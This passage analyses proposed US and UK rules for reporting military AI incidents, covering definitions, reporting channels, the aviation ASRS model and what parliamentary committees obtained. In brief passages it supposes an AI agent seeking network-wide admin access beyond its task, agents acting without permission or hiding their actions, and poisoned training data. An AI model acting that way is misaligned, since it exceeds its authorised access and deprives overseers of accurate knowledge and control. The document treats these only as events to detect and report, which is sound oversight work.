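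- behaves in a way that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy".

The parts about disengaging and about control and autonomy were new in June, as were the words "authorized parameters". The House may have changed the wording again before it passed the bill on 22 July, but the bill still included the reporting programme, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

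Only the first of the six parts requires actual harm. The part about disengaging is the easiest to apply, since an operator knows whether the system stopped. But it sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a munition that takes 20 seconds to disengage has "failed to respond". Read literally, it also covers a munition that never received the order because the enemy was jamming the radio. In a war with constant jamming, units could have to report such cases many times a day, even if the munition did what its designers intended when it lost contact.

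The part about control and autonomy is much vaguer, because the bill does not establish whose concerns count or how serious they must be. Suppose an AI agent updating a list of spare parts requests administrator access to the whole network. One officer might see this as an attempt to gain power, and another as the result of a badly written program. This part is useful because it could alert someone to such behaviour before any damage occurs. Limiting it to behaviour that would concern a reasonable operator would keep that advantage and make it easier to apply.

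The definition also depends on what counts as AI. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This is broad enough that a lawyer could argue it includes the Patriot air-defence system of 2003, which classified objects using rules that engineers had written.

### Vulnerabilities

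The House bill separately defines weaknesses that may not have caused any trouble yet. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component. It must be capable of materially affecting a mission, compromising the system's integrity, creating a safety risk or leading to unauthorised or unintended behaviour.

A red team might find that a pattern painted on the roof of a bus makes a munition classify the bus as a tank. That is a vulnerability, even if no enemy knows about it. If the munition attacks a painted bus during an operation, the attack is an incident.

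The word "materially" applies only to the effect on missions, so any systemic issue that could lead to unintended behaviour qualifies, however small the effect. All language models sometimes give false answers, so each would arguably have a reportable vulnerability on the day the department bought it. The bill requires prompt reporting of "any" covered vulnerability and has no exception for those the department already knows about.

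### Senator Kelly's definition

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a central record of incidents in section 6 of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). It would cover autonomous weapon systems and "artificial intelligence capabilities" that the department uses. The department would have to require reports of five kinds of event:

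- malfunctions that affect the use of force;
- unintended or anomalous behaviour by a weapon system;
- cases in which a system selected or engaged targets against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed";
- failures in the interaction between people and machines that affect command or control;
- other safety-related events that the defence secretary chooses to add.

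The words about engagement make a wrongly selected target reportable even if nobody fired. The bill also expressly includes "near-miss events". The House text does not use that term, but its part about foreseeable harm covers largely the same events.

Kelly's list is more specific about weapons than the House definition and weaker on everything else. The bill does not define an "artificial intelligence capability", so it is unclear how much office software it would cover. It also refers once to "artificial incident capabilities", presumably by mistake.

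### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions in 2024 that many civilian proposals use. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD separates near misses from harm, whereas the House puts both under "incident". The OECD also includes harm from a system that works as intended, such as surveillance software that violates people's rights. But it has no category for a failed mission, so a reconnaissance drone's failure to detect an enemy column would count as an incident only if it led to harm. Terms vary even within Congress, where a civilian House bill, the *AI Flaw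 Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would support voluntary reporting of AI "flaws".

### Three events under the American definitions

In the first example, which is invented, a vehicle classifier labels a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher and recommends it as a target. The officer enlarges the image, sees hay bales and rejects the recommendation.

In another invented case, a language model summarises a brigade's supply report and leaves out a line saying that one battalion has only one day of fuel left. A clerk who has read the full report notices the omission in time to send a fuel truck.

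In July 2025, during a US Navy test off the coast of California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reported the collision that August, using videos it had obtained. Competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats.

A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat pulling it. The support boat's captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop first reported that accident. A person familiar with the events told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error.

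| Definition | Truck recommended, then rejected | Fuel warning omitted, then noticed | Drone-boat accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishap rules | No, because there was no injury or damage | No, for the same reason | Yes, with the class depending mainly on the repair bill |
| House "incident", May draft | Probably, because the error could have caused significant harm | Probably, because a battalion could have run out of fuel | Yes, if the control software counts as AI |
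| House "incident", June text | Probably, for the same reason | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, on the same condition; a boat that ignored an order to disengage would also qualify on that ground |
| House "vulnerability" | Only if the error reveals a systemic problem | Only if the error reveals a systemic problem | Probably, if the software had a weakness that could recur |
| Kelly's bill | Probably, as a near miss | Unclear, because the software has no direct connection with weapons | Probably, as a failure of operator control |

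The duties on suppliers would add little. The Pentagon's existing cyber clause does not apply because nobody attacked a network, and Senator Gillibrand's proposed contract clause covers only frontier models and certain incidents.

The truck should be the easiest case for Kelly's bill, which is the only one to mention targets that nobody attacked. However, the Pentagon maintains that officers, not its AI tools, "select" targets. A unit could likewise claim that its classifier had only recommended the truck. The event would still count as a near miss, but adding the word "recommended" to the clause about targets would make clear that the clause covers it too.

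Under the House definition, whether an omission must be reported depends on what the missing line said. If the model had left out a delivery of printer paper instead of the fuel warning, it would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have to report it because it would not have threatened significant harm. An engineer who saw only the reports of serious omissions would greatly underestimate how often the model drops lines.

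The mishap rules work well for the boats because the accidents were visible and damaged property. A definition of an AI incident would mainly add a common label. A mishap's class depends on how much the accident cost and how badly it hurt people, not on whether software was steering. With an AI label, a team testing autonomous boats for another service could search for similar failures before sending out its own crews.

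The capsizing also shows how much a mishap's class can depend on luck. Since the captain apparently needed no treatment, only the damage to the boats could have put the accident above Class E. If he had drowned, the same sudden acceleration would have caused a Class A mishap.

### Software, operator or data

After an accident, people will disagree about whether AI caused it. At least three companies worked on the drone-boat programme: the two builders and L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. According to Reuters, the problems included a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Each company could truthfully say that its product had worked in earlier tests, and could point to mistakes by the people running this test.

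Targeting errors will be at least as hard to attribute. Suppose a tool recommends a building that an armed group left a month ago. The image is five weeks old, the model has correctly recognised the vehicles in it, and the screen does not show the image's date. An officer with 30 seconds to decide approves the attack. A newer image, a better screen or more time might each have prevented the error. If a reporting form has space for only one cause, the recorded cause will depend on who fills in the form. The unit will probably blame the software, and the supplier will probably blame the officer or the data.

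The House definition could encourage such arguments, because all six of its parts describe something the AI system does. People who misread or disregard correct information from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988, may cause a disaster that fits none of them. The June text lists failures of "human-machine teaming" among the risks the programme should identify, but the definition does not include them. Kelly's bill would cover such failures if they affected command or operator control.

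A better rule would require a report whenever an AI system was involved in a harmful event or a near miss, and leave investigators to determine the cause. They could record several contributing factors, such as old data and a poor screen. A unit could file a report without admitting fault or accusing its supplier.

Investigators would also need evidence of what happened. Kelly's bill would require systems, as far as practicable, to record target selection, the reasons for it and the operator's actions. For the abandoned building, those records should include the screen as the officer saw it. Otherwise, investigators might see the original image with its date and wrongly conclude that the officer had ignored a clear warning.

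### Failures nobody notices

People can report only the errors they discover. A staff officer who has time to read only a model's summary of a report cannot see what the summary left out. Similarly, if a classifier fails to detect a rocket launcher, nothing appears on the screen for an officer to question.

Some errors also destroy the evidence that they happened. If an officer approves an attack on the farmer's truck, the unit's log may record only a destroyed rocket launcher. Unless someone examines the wreckage or hears from the farmer's family, the unit will mistake this worst kind of error for a success.

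Counts of reported incidents can therefore be misleading. In the earlier hypothetical test of a targeting tool, officers with 30 seconds per recommendation would report 16 near misses and approve 24 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. Officers with three minutes would report 32 near misses and approve 8 errors. A commander who compared only the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the officers with more time were performing worse.

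An army can estimate how many errors it has missed by having two people check the same recommendations independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 appearing on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so that reviewer probably finds about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five probably remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

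The army could check a random sample of summaries against the original documents. If three of 200 summaries omit something important, the estimated rate is 1.5%, or about 150 in every 10,000. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 430. Even 30 might be far more than users had reported.

The House definition of a vulnerability covers a rate of omissions found in an audit, as a "systemic issue", even if nobody can identify a day when a missing line caused harm. If the department required such audits, it could learn about failures that would never appear in an incident report.

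### Broad and narrow definitions

Wiley objected to the breadth of the May draft, partly because it included undefined "harms" and did not make clear who would have to report. Less than two weeks after Wiley published its objections, the committee reported an even broader version that also left "harm" undefined.

A single unit could have to file hundreds of reports. In the earlier example of two regions, a classifier wrongly flagged 594 civilian vehicles in the south. Each of those errors could arguably have caused significant harm, and the House text has no exception for errors within the rate that testers had predicted. If each report took 15 minutes, the unit would spend almost 150 hours on them. Officers would stop reporting or start copying the same text into every form, and a report about an ambulance might go unnoticed among hundreds about farm trucks.

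The Federation of American Scientists argues for a broad definition in its proposal for a national hub for AI incident reports. The hub would adopt the OECD's definitions of both incidents and hazards, to give agencies as much data as possible for setting standards and designing safeguards. This is a strong argument while a technology is new, because nobody yet knows which small failures are early signs of large ones. If a narrow definition excludes the wrong failures, its drafters may never find out, because the reports that would reveal the mistake won't be collected.

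However, the proposed hub would be voluntary, so a broad definition would impose little burden. The burden would be much greater under the House's proposal, which would legally require the department to report everything the definition covers.

Narrow definitions produce more consistent figures. Officers can tell whether a boat has sunk, but they may disagree about whether an error could have caused "significant" harm. Consistency matters because the House bill would require annual counts for Congress. If one service reported every rejected target and another only those near a school, their counts would not be comparable. Changing the definition later could also make AI look more dangerous when only the reporting had changed.

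The department could get most of the benefits of both by requiring prompt individual reports for a short list of events:

- a death, an injury or serious damage in which AI was involved;
- an attack, or a recommendation to attack, against friendly forces or a protected site such as a hospital;
- a system that leaves its authorised area or does not stop when told to;
- an AI agent that acts without permission or hides what it has done.

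Software could count the other errors. Each time an officer rejected a recommendation, the system would save the image, the model's version number and a reason the officer picked from a short menu. Engineers would receive every case, and the officer would lose only a few seconds.

A unit would then file a report when it found more errors than expected from testing. For example, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 6% should wrongly flag about 120 of every 2,000 civilian vehicles. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance, is √(2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 10.6. Chance alone would very rarely produce more than about 152 wrong flags, three standard deviations above the expected number, so a higher count would justify an investigation. The unit would need to check a sample of all the classifier's flags as well as those that officers rejected, because tired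 officers who approved more of the wrong flags would otherwise make the classifier appear to improve.

Known weaknesses need a similar rule. The department could require one report for each weakness in each version of a model, with an update if someone exploits the weakness or it proves worse than the supplier disclosed. A language model's tendency to give false answers would then take up one entry per version in the records instead of thousands.

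## Collecting reports and acting on them

A report of an AI incident is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose three brigades use the same vehicle classifier, and the supplier updates it on Monday. On Wednesday, a lieutenant in one brigade sees that it has labelled an ambulance with open rear doors as a rocket launcher, and rejects the recommendation. The other two brigades have the same update and will soon encounter ambulances too. To warn them in time, somebody has to find out which units use that version, obtain its logs and tell all three brigades to return to the previous version.

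### The 2023 repository

In November 2023, the Pentagon announced an "AI Incident Repository" to collect such cases, as part of CDAO's responsible-AI toolkit, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*. The repository would let developers review past incidents and failures to improve later systems, but it was still in development and not yet available to the department's staff. CDAO was also preparing guidance on responding to incidents, with a web application for users who wanted to audit a system.

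It is unclear whether the repository ever opened. In June 2026, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* called the House's reporting programme "first-of-its-kind", which suggests that the repository had not become a department-wide reporting system. The evidence is indirect, because CDAO could have built a small internal collection without outside lawyers hearing of it. Even a finished repository might not have helped the other two brigades, since CDAO designed it to inform future development rather than to send out warnings.

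In the meantime, the toolkit linked to the public AI Incident Database. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) counted 2,813 reports there in September 2023, covering 547 incidents. The reports are news stories submitted by members of the public, so the database includes only failures that journalists have discovered, and journalists would be unlikely to hear about the lieutenant's ambulance.

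### Existing military channels

American military units have several ways to report problems. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each run an online system for mishaps, hazards and near misses, and some aircrew can report their own mistakes through programmes that protect their identity. Units report suspected cyber attacks to network defenders and possible breaches of the law of war up the chain of command. Since 2016, outside researchers have also been able to report security flaws in the Defense Department's public-facing systems to its Cyber Crime Center.

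The lieutenant could reasonably file a near miss with the Army's safety staff, ask the network defenders whether an enemy had tampered with the update, or call the supplier's help desk. If the officers in the three brigades each chose a different option, each office would receive one odd report and none would see a pattern.

Britain has a similar mixture of channels. Military aircrew and engineers file air safety occurrence reports, other personnel use the ministry's general system for safety incidents and lessons, and the Defence Accident Investigation Branch investigates serious accidents. Personnel can use these channels to report a dangerous AI system as they would any other equipment. The channels suit a drone that flies outside its area better than a planning assistant that leaves a line out of a summary, because the omission does not look like a safety matter. It is unclear whether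 any of the British forms has a separate category for AI.

Britain also failed to act on a warning about one of its military aircraft. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review found that a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, and that this should have alerted the people responsible for the fleet. The RAF knew about the rupture, so another reporting form would not have saved the aircraft. Somebody needed to recognise that the same design could fail elsewhere and have the authority to act.

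### One official and three levels of response

The U.S. House of Representatives programme would give one official the job of collecting reports and acting on them. The subcommittee draft of May 2026 describes the procedure most fully, but later versions may differ.

Under the draft, the defense secretary would designate an official to receive all reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, put them into a standard form and look for trends. The official could issue alerts and recommendations. The secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting, but the draft sets no specific deadline and does not identify who in a unit must report.

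If all reports went to a single recipient, the lieutenant would not have to diagnose the fault to know where to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws on nine American industries, describes a civilian precedent. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

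The official would then sort each report by the response it needs. The draft gives no criteria for this, but the ambulance report could be assigned to any of the three levels, depending on the cause.

| Level | Possible cause | What the draft requires after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One drone has a dirty camera lens | Nothing further |
| Programme | The update misreads open doors in every unit that has it | The official coordinates any response the secretary considers appropriate |
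| Department-wide | The fault is in a base model that other programmes also use | The same, plus a written corrective plan and proof that the programme has carried it out |

On Wednesday, neither the lieutenant nor the official knows the cause. Hastily blaming a dirty lens would leave the other brigades without a warning. The official could avoid this by treating any fault in a shared model as a problem for the whole programme until the logs showed otherwise.

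The draft provides no money or staff for this work. If each of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects produced two reports a month and each report took an hour to sort, the official would need about four full-time analysts just to sort them, before anyone investigated causes.

### Logs, corrective plans and proof

To find the cause, analysts need records of what the model did and what the lieutenant saw. The draft requires a mechanism for "timely access" to logs, system data and information about the model. It does not oblige suppliers to keep logs or hand them over, so the department would still need to require this in its contracts.

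The official could then respond with repairs, retesting or limits on where units may use the system. In a department-wide case, the official would have to require a corrective action plan. A good plan for the ambulances would return all three brigades to the old version the same day, add images of vehicles with open doors to the training data, and name the engineer responsible and the deadline. If the plan were only "The supplier will improve the model", nobody could tell when the supplier had carried it out.

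The department would also have to validate that the programme has implemented the plan's measures "before continued operational use". This is the strongest requirement in the draft, but a team could satisfy it by showing that it installed a patch, without showing that the patch works. It also covers only the measures, "if any", in the plan, so the department would have nothing to validate if the plan proposed none.

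Showing that a fix to a classifier works need not take long. Engineers could apply the 299-trial test to new images of ambulances with open doors. They would also have to rerun the older tests, in case the fix had made the model miss real rocket launchers. A separate section of the draft would have the department write rules for the "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons and of software that influences the use of force. Those rules could include such tests.

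Withdrawing a useful classifier for two weeks could also cause more mistakes than the fault would. The draft contains no exception for urgent military need, so the official might avoid the department-wide category just to keep the classifier running. It would be better to let units keep using it under a restriction, such as checking every target near a road to a hospital, while engineers test the fix. The restriction should have an expiry date, because a temporary workaround can easily become permanent.

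### Protecting the person who reports

The draft requires the programme to emphasise "non-punitive reporting". Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report in good faith through a protected process. The department could not retaliate against them, take action against their contracts or punish them at work on the basis of the report "alone".

The word "alone" weakens the protection, because a commander who resented a report could give the lieutenant a poor evaluation and cite lateness or a bad attitude. The draft does not specify who would investigate such a case or what remedy the lieutenant could get if a complaint succeeded. Service members can already take complaints of reprisal to an inspector general under the Military Whistleblower Protection Act. But that law mainly protects reports of serious matters, such as lawbreaking or a substantial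 danger to public safety, so a report of a classifier's mistake that an officer caught might not qualify.

The protection also covers only the report, not the mistake it describes. Suppose a captain approved an attack on an ambulance, then realised the mistake and reported it. The department could not punish the captain for reporting, but it could still punish the captain for the attack. Punishment is right if the captain was reckless. But if the captain had 30 seconds to decide and was relying on a misleading screen, the prospect of punishment gives other officers in the same position a reason to stay silent, and the fault in the screen is not fixed.

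### What Congress would receive

The secretary would send the congressional defence committees a report each year from 2027 to 2031. It would give the number of incident reports at each level, describe trends, recurring risks and corrective actions, and recommend changes to testing, buying or deployment. The annual report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

An unclassified report can still be kept from the public, as DOT&E's annual reports were when the Pentagon restricted them to access-card holders. The draft does not require publication, and a cautious department could put everything informative in the annex. The draft also does not require figures on how much units used each system, which the committees would need to compare one year with the next.

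### The Kelly bill and the Senate committee's text

The repository in Senator Kelly's bill differs from the House programme mainly in what happens after a report arrives.

| | House subcommittee draft | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | One designated official | The secretary, who sets up the repository |
| Sorting | Three levels of response | None specified |
| After a report | Coordinated response; plan and proof in department-wide cases | Analysis of trends, with findings shared across the department |
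| Protection | Good-faith reports by staff and suppliers | Operators can raise concerns about reliability or screens and controls "without fear of reprisal" |
| Congress | Annual unclassified report, 2027–2031 | Classified briefing at least twice a year |

The repository section of the U.S. Senate text of Kelly's bill includes no corrective plan and no power to suspend a system. Another section partly makes up for this. Before the department could field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision, DOT&E would have to certify that it was reliable, which includes retesting after any significant software update, including a fix. This requirement would not cover the lieutenant's classifier, because a person decides whether to attack.

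The Kelly bill would also establish an office to reduce civilian harm and coordinate investigations of it. If the classifier contributed to an attack on an ambulance, both the office and the repository would need the facts, but the bill does not require them to share what they find. Investigators might conclude that an officer made a mistake while engineers treated the same event as a software fault, and neither group would have the full account.

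The Senate Armed Services Committee's own draft of the 2027 NDAA includes an incident repository. The repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the draft takes substantial parts from Kelly's bill, according to Arms Control Today. It is unclear whether those parts include Kelly's protections for operators or the twice-yearly briefing. Like Kelly's bill, the draft also requires records of target selection.

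The House procedure is better for getting faults fixed, while Kelly's would inform Congress sooner. Negotiators could combine them fairly easily, since a classified briefing every six months is compatible with an unclassified annual report.

Suppliers might send their reports somewhere else. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed requiring companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report serious incidents within 72 hours or seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the supplier of the classifier reported a corrupted update to one office and the lieutenant reported an ambulance to another, an analyst would need access to both reports to connect them.

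### The aviation model

Kelly's bill requires the secretary to copy aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of a missed warning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

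The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, pays for ASRS but has NASA run it. Pilots hesitate to admit a mistake to an agency that can suspend their licences. NASA cannot, and Wei and Heim give this as one reason why pilots trust the system.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the sender, and then remove names and other identifying details. The sender gets a dated slip as proof. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within 10 days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, though it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

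When a report reveals a continuing danger, such as two runways with confusing signs, NASA alerts the FAA, the airport or whoever else can correct it, but it cannot order anyone to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of the reports with names removed.

ASRS received more than two million reports between 1975 and 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year. The yearly number grew to nearly 100,000 by the late 2010s. The reports are good for discovering how things go wrong but bad for measuring how often, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and did not report it.

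### What changes in a military setting

An army could copy the form and the newsletter, but NASA's independence would be harder to reproduce. The House's designated official would work for the same department as the person reporting and the commander who writes that person's evaluation. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. If the secretary chose the head of the former CDAO as the designated official, that office would have this problem, because it would be both promoting AI and counting its failures. DOT&E is more independent, but it has lost much of its staff.

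Removing names also protects soldiers less than it protects airline pilots. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a common airliner, but if one battalion is trying out a new munition, perhaps a dozen people could have written the report, and their commander will probably guess who did.

Secrecy limits who can learn from a report. An enemy who knew that open doors confused the classifier could exploit the weakness, so the Army could not publish the lieutenant's story in a newsletter. But on Wednesday the other brigades need only an instruction, such as "Return to the previous version and check all vehicles near medical sites", which reveals much less than the full explanation. The engineers can get the details on a classified network.

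Military failures may also be deliberate, whereas an airline pilot who reads a confusing sign can usually assume it isn't a trap. Analysts investigating the ambulance case would have to consider whether someone had poisoned the training data or altered the update, and they might need to keep their investigation quiet in the meantime.

Full immunity is impossible when civilians have died, because the armed forces have to investigate possible war crimes. Aviation's ASRS also gives no immunity for accidents or crimes. In some American military accident investigations, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements made under that promise to punish anyone. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence. The department could separate safety and legal investigations in the same way for serious AI incidents.

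### Mandatory or voluntary reporting

A reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold someone accountable for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, because the two aims call for different designs. Officers will include embarrassing details in a report if they expect it to be used for learning, but not if they expect a penalty.

In the industries studied, mandatory reporting usually applies to severe harm, such as deaths, and the reports go to a regulator. Reporting obligations can also change behaviour. One study found that complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies became more careful.

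The wording of an obligation can also let companies avoid it. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers avoided a vague duty to hand over documents on safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for those same problems. A supplier could likewise avoid reporting an AI incident by disputing whether it meets the terms "materially" and "significant" in the House definition.

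Voluntary systems are better at collecting near misses, which are much more common than harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But voluntary systems depend on people wanting to use them. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and had NASA run the copy, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

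Dixon and Frase make a stronger case for mandatory reporting. They cite an analysis in which New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The ratio of about 63 to 1 overstates the difference, because the voluntary system asked for only the most serious events and New York's included many less serious complications. But the difference in what the systems covered probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

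They also credit New York's data with making surgery safer. After the state introduced new procedures in 2001, operations on the wrong patient or body part fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. This is weak evidence, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

For AI in general, Dixon and Frase recommend a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, which would let people harmed by a system report it themselves. In a war, villagers whose ambulance came under fire may know things that no log contains, but none of the American proposals gives them a way to report to the repository. Aid organisations could pass on the villagers' accounts if the department gave them a contact.

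The House draft is already partly a hybrid, because it combines a duty to report with a protected process for individuals. Its weakness is that both kinds of report go to the official who decides whether to restrict the system. The department would probably learn more if it kept the duty to report serious events but sent confidential reports of near misses to a body outside the chain of command whose staff are cleared to read classified information. That body could remove the names and pass the technical facts to the official the same day.

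### How a reporting system fails

Units may not report incidents even when they are required to. The secretary can order every unit to take part, which the railway regulator could not do, but a unit can comply by filing "nothing to report" every quarter. Officers under fire will put off a long form until they have forgotten the details. Others will not bother to report a fault they have learned to work around, which is dangerous for replacements who don't know about it.

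People's fear of reporting is harder to reduce than the paperwork involved. Wei and Heim cite research showing that some people worry about being identified even when a system is anonymous. Anonymity also prevents analysts from asking the reporter for missing details. A confidential system, in which only a few analysts know the reporter's name, suits technical faults better, but it could quickly lose people's trust if even one name leaked.

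Secrecy can keep a submitted report from the people who need it. If the lieutenant's brigade uses the classifier in a highly classified programme, the supplier's engineers may not have clearance to read the report, and the analysts may be unable to tell an ordinary Army unit that the same fault affects its trucks. Someone has to be responsible for writing a version that each group may read.

Many entries will be too vague to use. "AI gave wrong result, operator corrected it" could describe many different events. A useful entry would read, "Version 4.2 labelled an ambulance as a rocket launcher at 14:10, with a score of 88%. The rear doors were open. I rejected it after 20 seconds because I saw the red cross." Software could fill in most of this, but only the lieutenant who rejected the label can explain how they recognised the mistake. That explanation may be the most useful part, because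 it shows that an operator might miss the same mistake at night, when the red cross would not be visible.

The last failure is not telling people what happened after they filed a report. Some railway companies left their programme because they saw no results from it, and soldiers will also conclude that reporting achieves nothing if nobody answers them. A short reply, such as "We reproduced the fault, and your brigade has gone back to the previous version", takes very little effort and lets the soldier who filed the report object if the faulty version is still running.

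### How to read the number of reports

More reports can mean that a system is failing more often, that more people are using it or that people have become more willing to report. For example, if an army improves its classifier and makes reporting easier at the same time, reports may rise even though the classifier fails less often.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 15,000 |
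| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 150 |
| Errors that caused harm, all reported | 4 | 3 |
| Near misses | 196 | 147 |
| Near misses reported | 16 | 57 |
| Total reports | 20 | 60 |

The number of reports triples, although the error rate falls from 2% to 1%. Reports also rise relative to use, from 2 per 1,000 recommendations in the first year to 4 in the second. A committee that saw only these figures might demand the withdrawal of a classifier whose error rate had halved. If the next commander then punished officers for high numbers of reports, reports would fall and the classifier would appear to improve.

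The separate numbers of harmful events and near misses are more informative than the total number of reports. Harmful events, such as the destruction of an ambulance, are hard to hide, so they are likely to be recorded in both years. Here harmful events fall from 4 to 3 while reported near misses rise from 16 to 57, which suggests that reporting improved. But counts of 4 and 3 are too small to show on their own that the classifier improved.

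A random check, like the one for summaries, would give better evidence if it were large enough. If reviewers checked 500 recommendations from each year, they would expect to find about 10 errors in the first year and 5 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they checked 2,000 from each year, they would expect about 40 and 20, which would be fairly strong evidence of improvement.

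In the United States, for example, the car safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, according to Dixon and Frase. After a 2021 order required companies to report crashes, the regulator recorded 522 between July 2021 and May 2023. The monthly number rose from less than one to about 23. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is of investigations and the second is of reports, and more cars had the technology by the later period. But driving software could hardly have become more than 20 times as dangerous so quickly, so most of the increase must have come from the new order and the different way of counting.

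A rising count is more worrying when nearly all incidents are already being reported. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Perfect reporting could raise that count by only about 10%, so a doubling would almost certainly mean more collisions. Military AI reporting is far less complete. In the first years of a new programme, Congress should probably worry more about a service that reports almost nothing than about one that reports a lot.

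## What legislative committees demanded and what they obtained

A committee can obtain a promise, a report, a change in practice or a law, and these differ greatly in value. By early December 2026, committees in Britain and the United States had obtained many answers, several reporting duties and some new internal rules. Neither country had a law setting detailed standards for human control of military AI, although negotiators in Congress were deciding whether to include such standards in the annual defence act.

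### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It accepted that AI could help the armed forces but concluded that the MOD had not lived up to the title of its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The government replied in February 2024.

| What the committee recommended | How the government answered |
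|---|---|
| Human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life | It agreed that people must remain responsible, but kept its own term, "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| An operational definition of autonomous weapons | It declined to adopt one |
| Testing standards that cover data quality, resilience and how people work with the machine | It relied on existing safety rules and on guidance the ministry was preparing |
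| A procurement system suited to software and data, even if that meant revolutionary change | It pointed to reforms already under way |
| International leadership on limiting AI in nuclear command and control | It repeated that people would always keep political control of British nuclear weapons |

The government's refusal to adopt a definition mattered most. The committee had proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. The government replied that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and could hinder international talks. The worry is reasonable, since people still argue about the Pentagon's definition.

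An outsider could apply the Lords' definition of fully autonomous weapons, because it depends only on whether an operator has to act after activation. A loitering munition sent to attack any tank in a set area would meet that definition but might not meet the MOD's, so Parliament has no independent way to check the ministry's promise not to develop such weapons.

The most concrete change after the report was JSP 936, the ministry's rulebook on dependable AI, which appeared 11 months later. The committee was only partly responsible for it, because the 2022 principles needed detailed rules anyway. The ministry can also rewrite JSP 936 without asking Parliament.

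The Lords debated the report in April 2024. By then the committee no longer existed, because the House had appointed it for a single inquiry. Its members therefore could not recall ministers as a committee a year later to ask about progress on the testing standards.

### The Commons Defence Committee

The House of Commons Defence Committee is permanent, so it can return to a subject. In its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, it complained mainly that the Ministry of Defence was too slow. The committee found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it did, and thought the ministry still treated AI as a novelty. It asked for more specialists, better data and computing, and easier access to contracts for small companies.

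Some of this would help with testing as well as buying, because a ministry with no data scientists cannot test a supplier's model. But the committee did not ask for the kind of evidence the Lords had wanted, such as standards for how well a person and a machine perform together.

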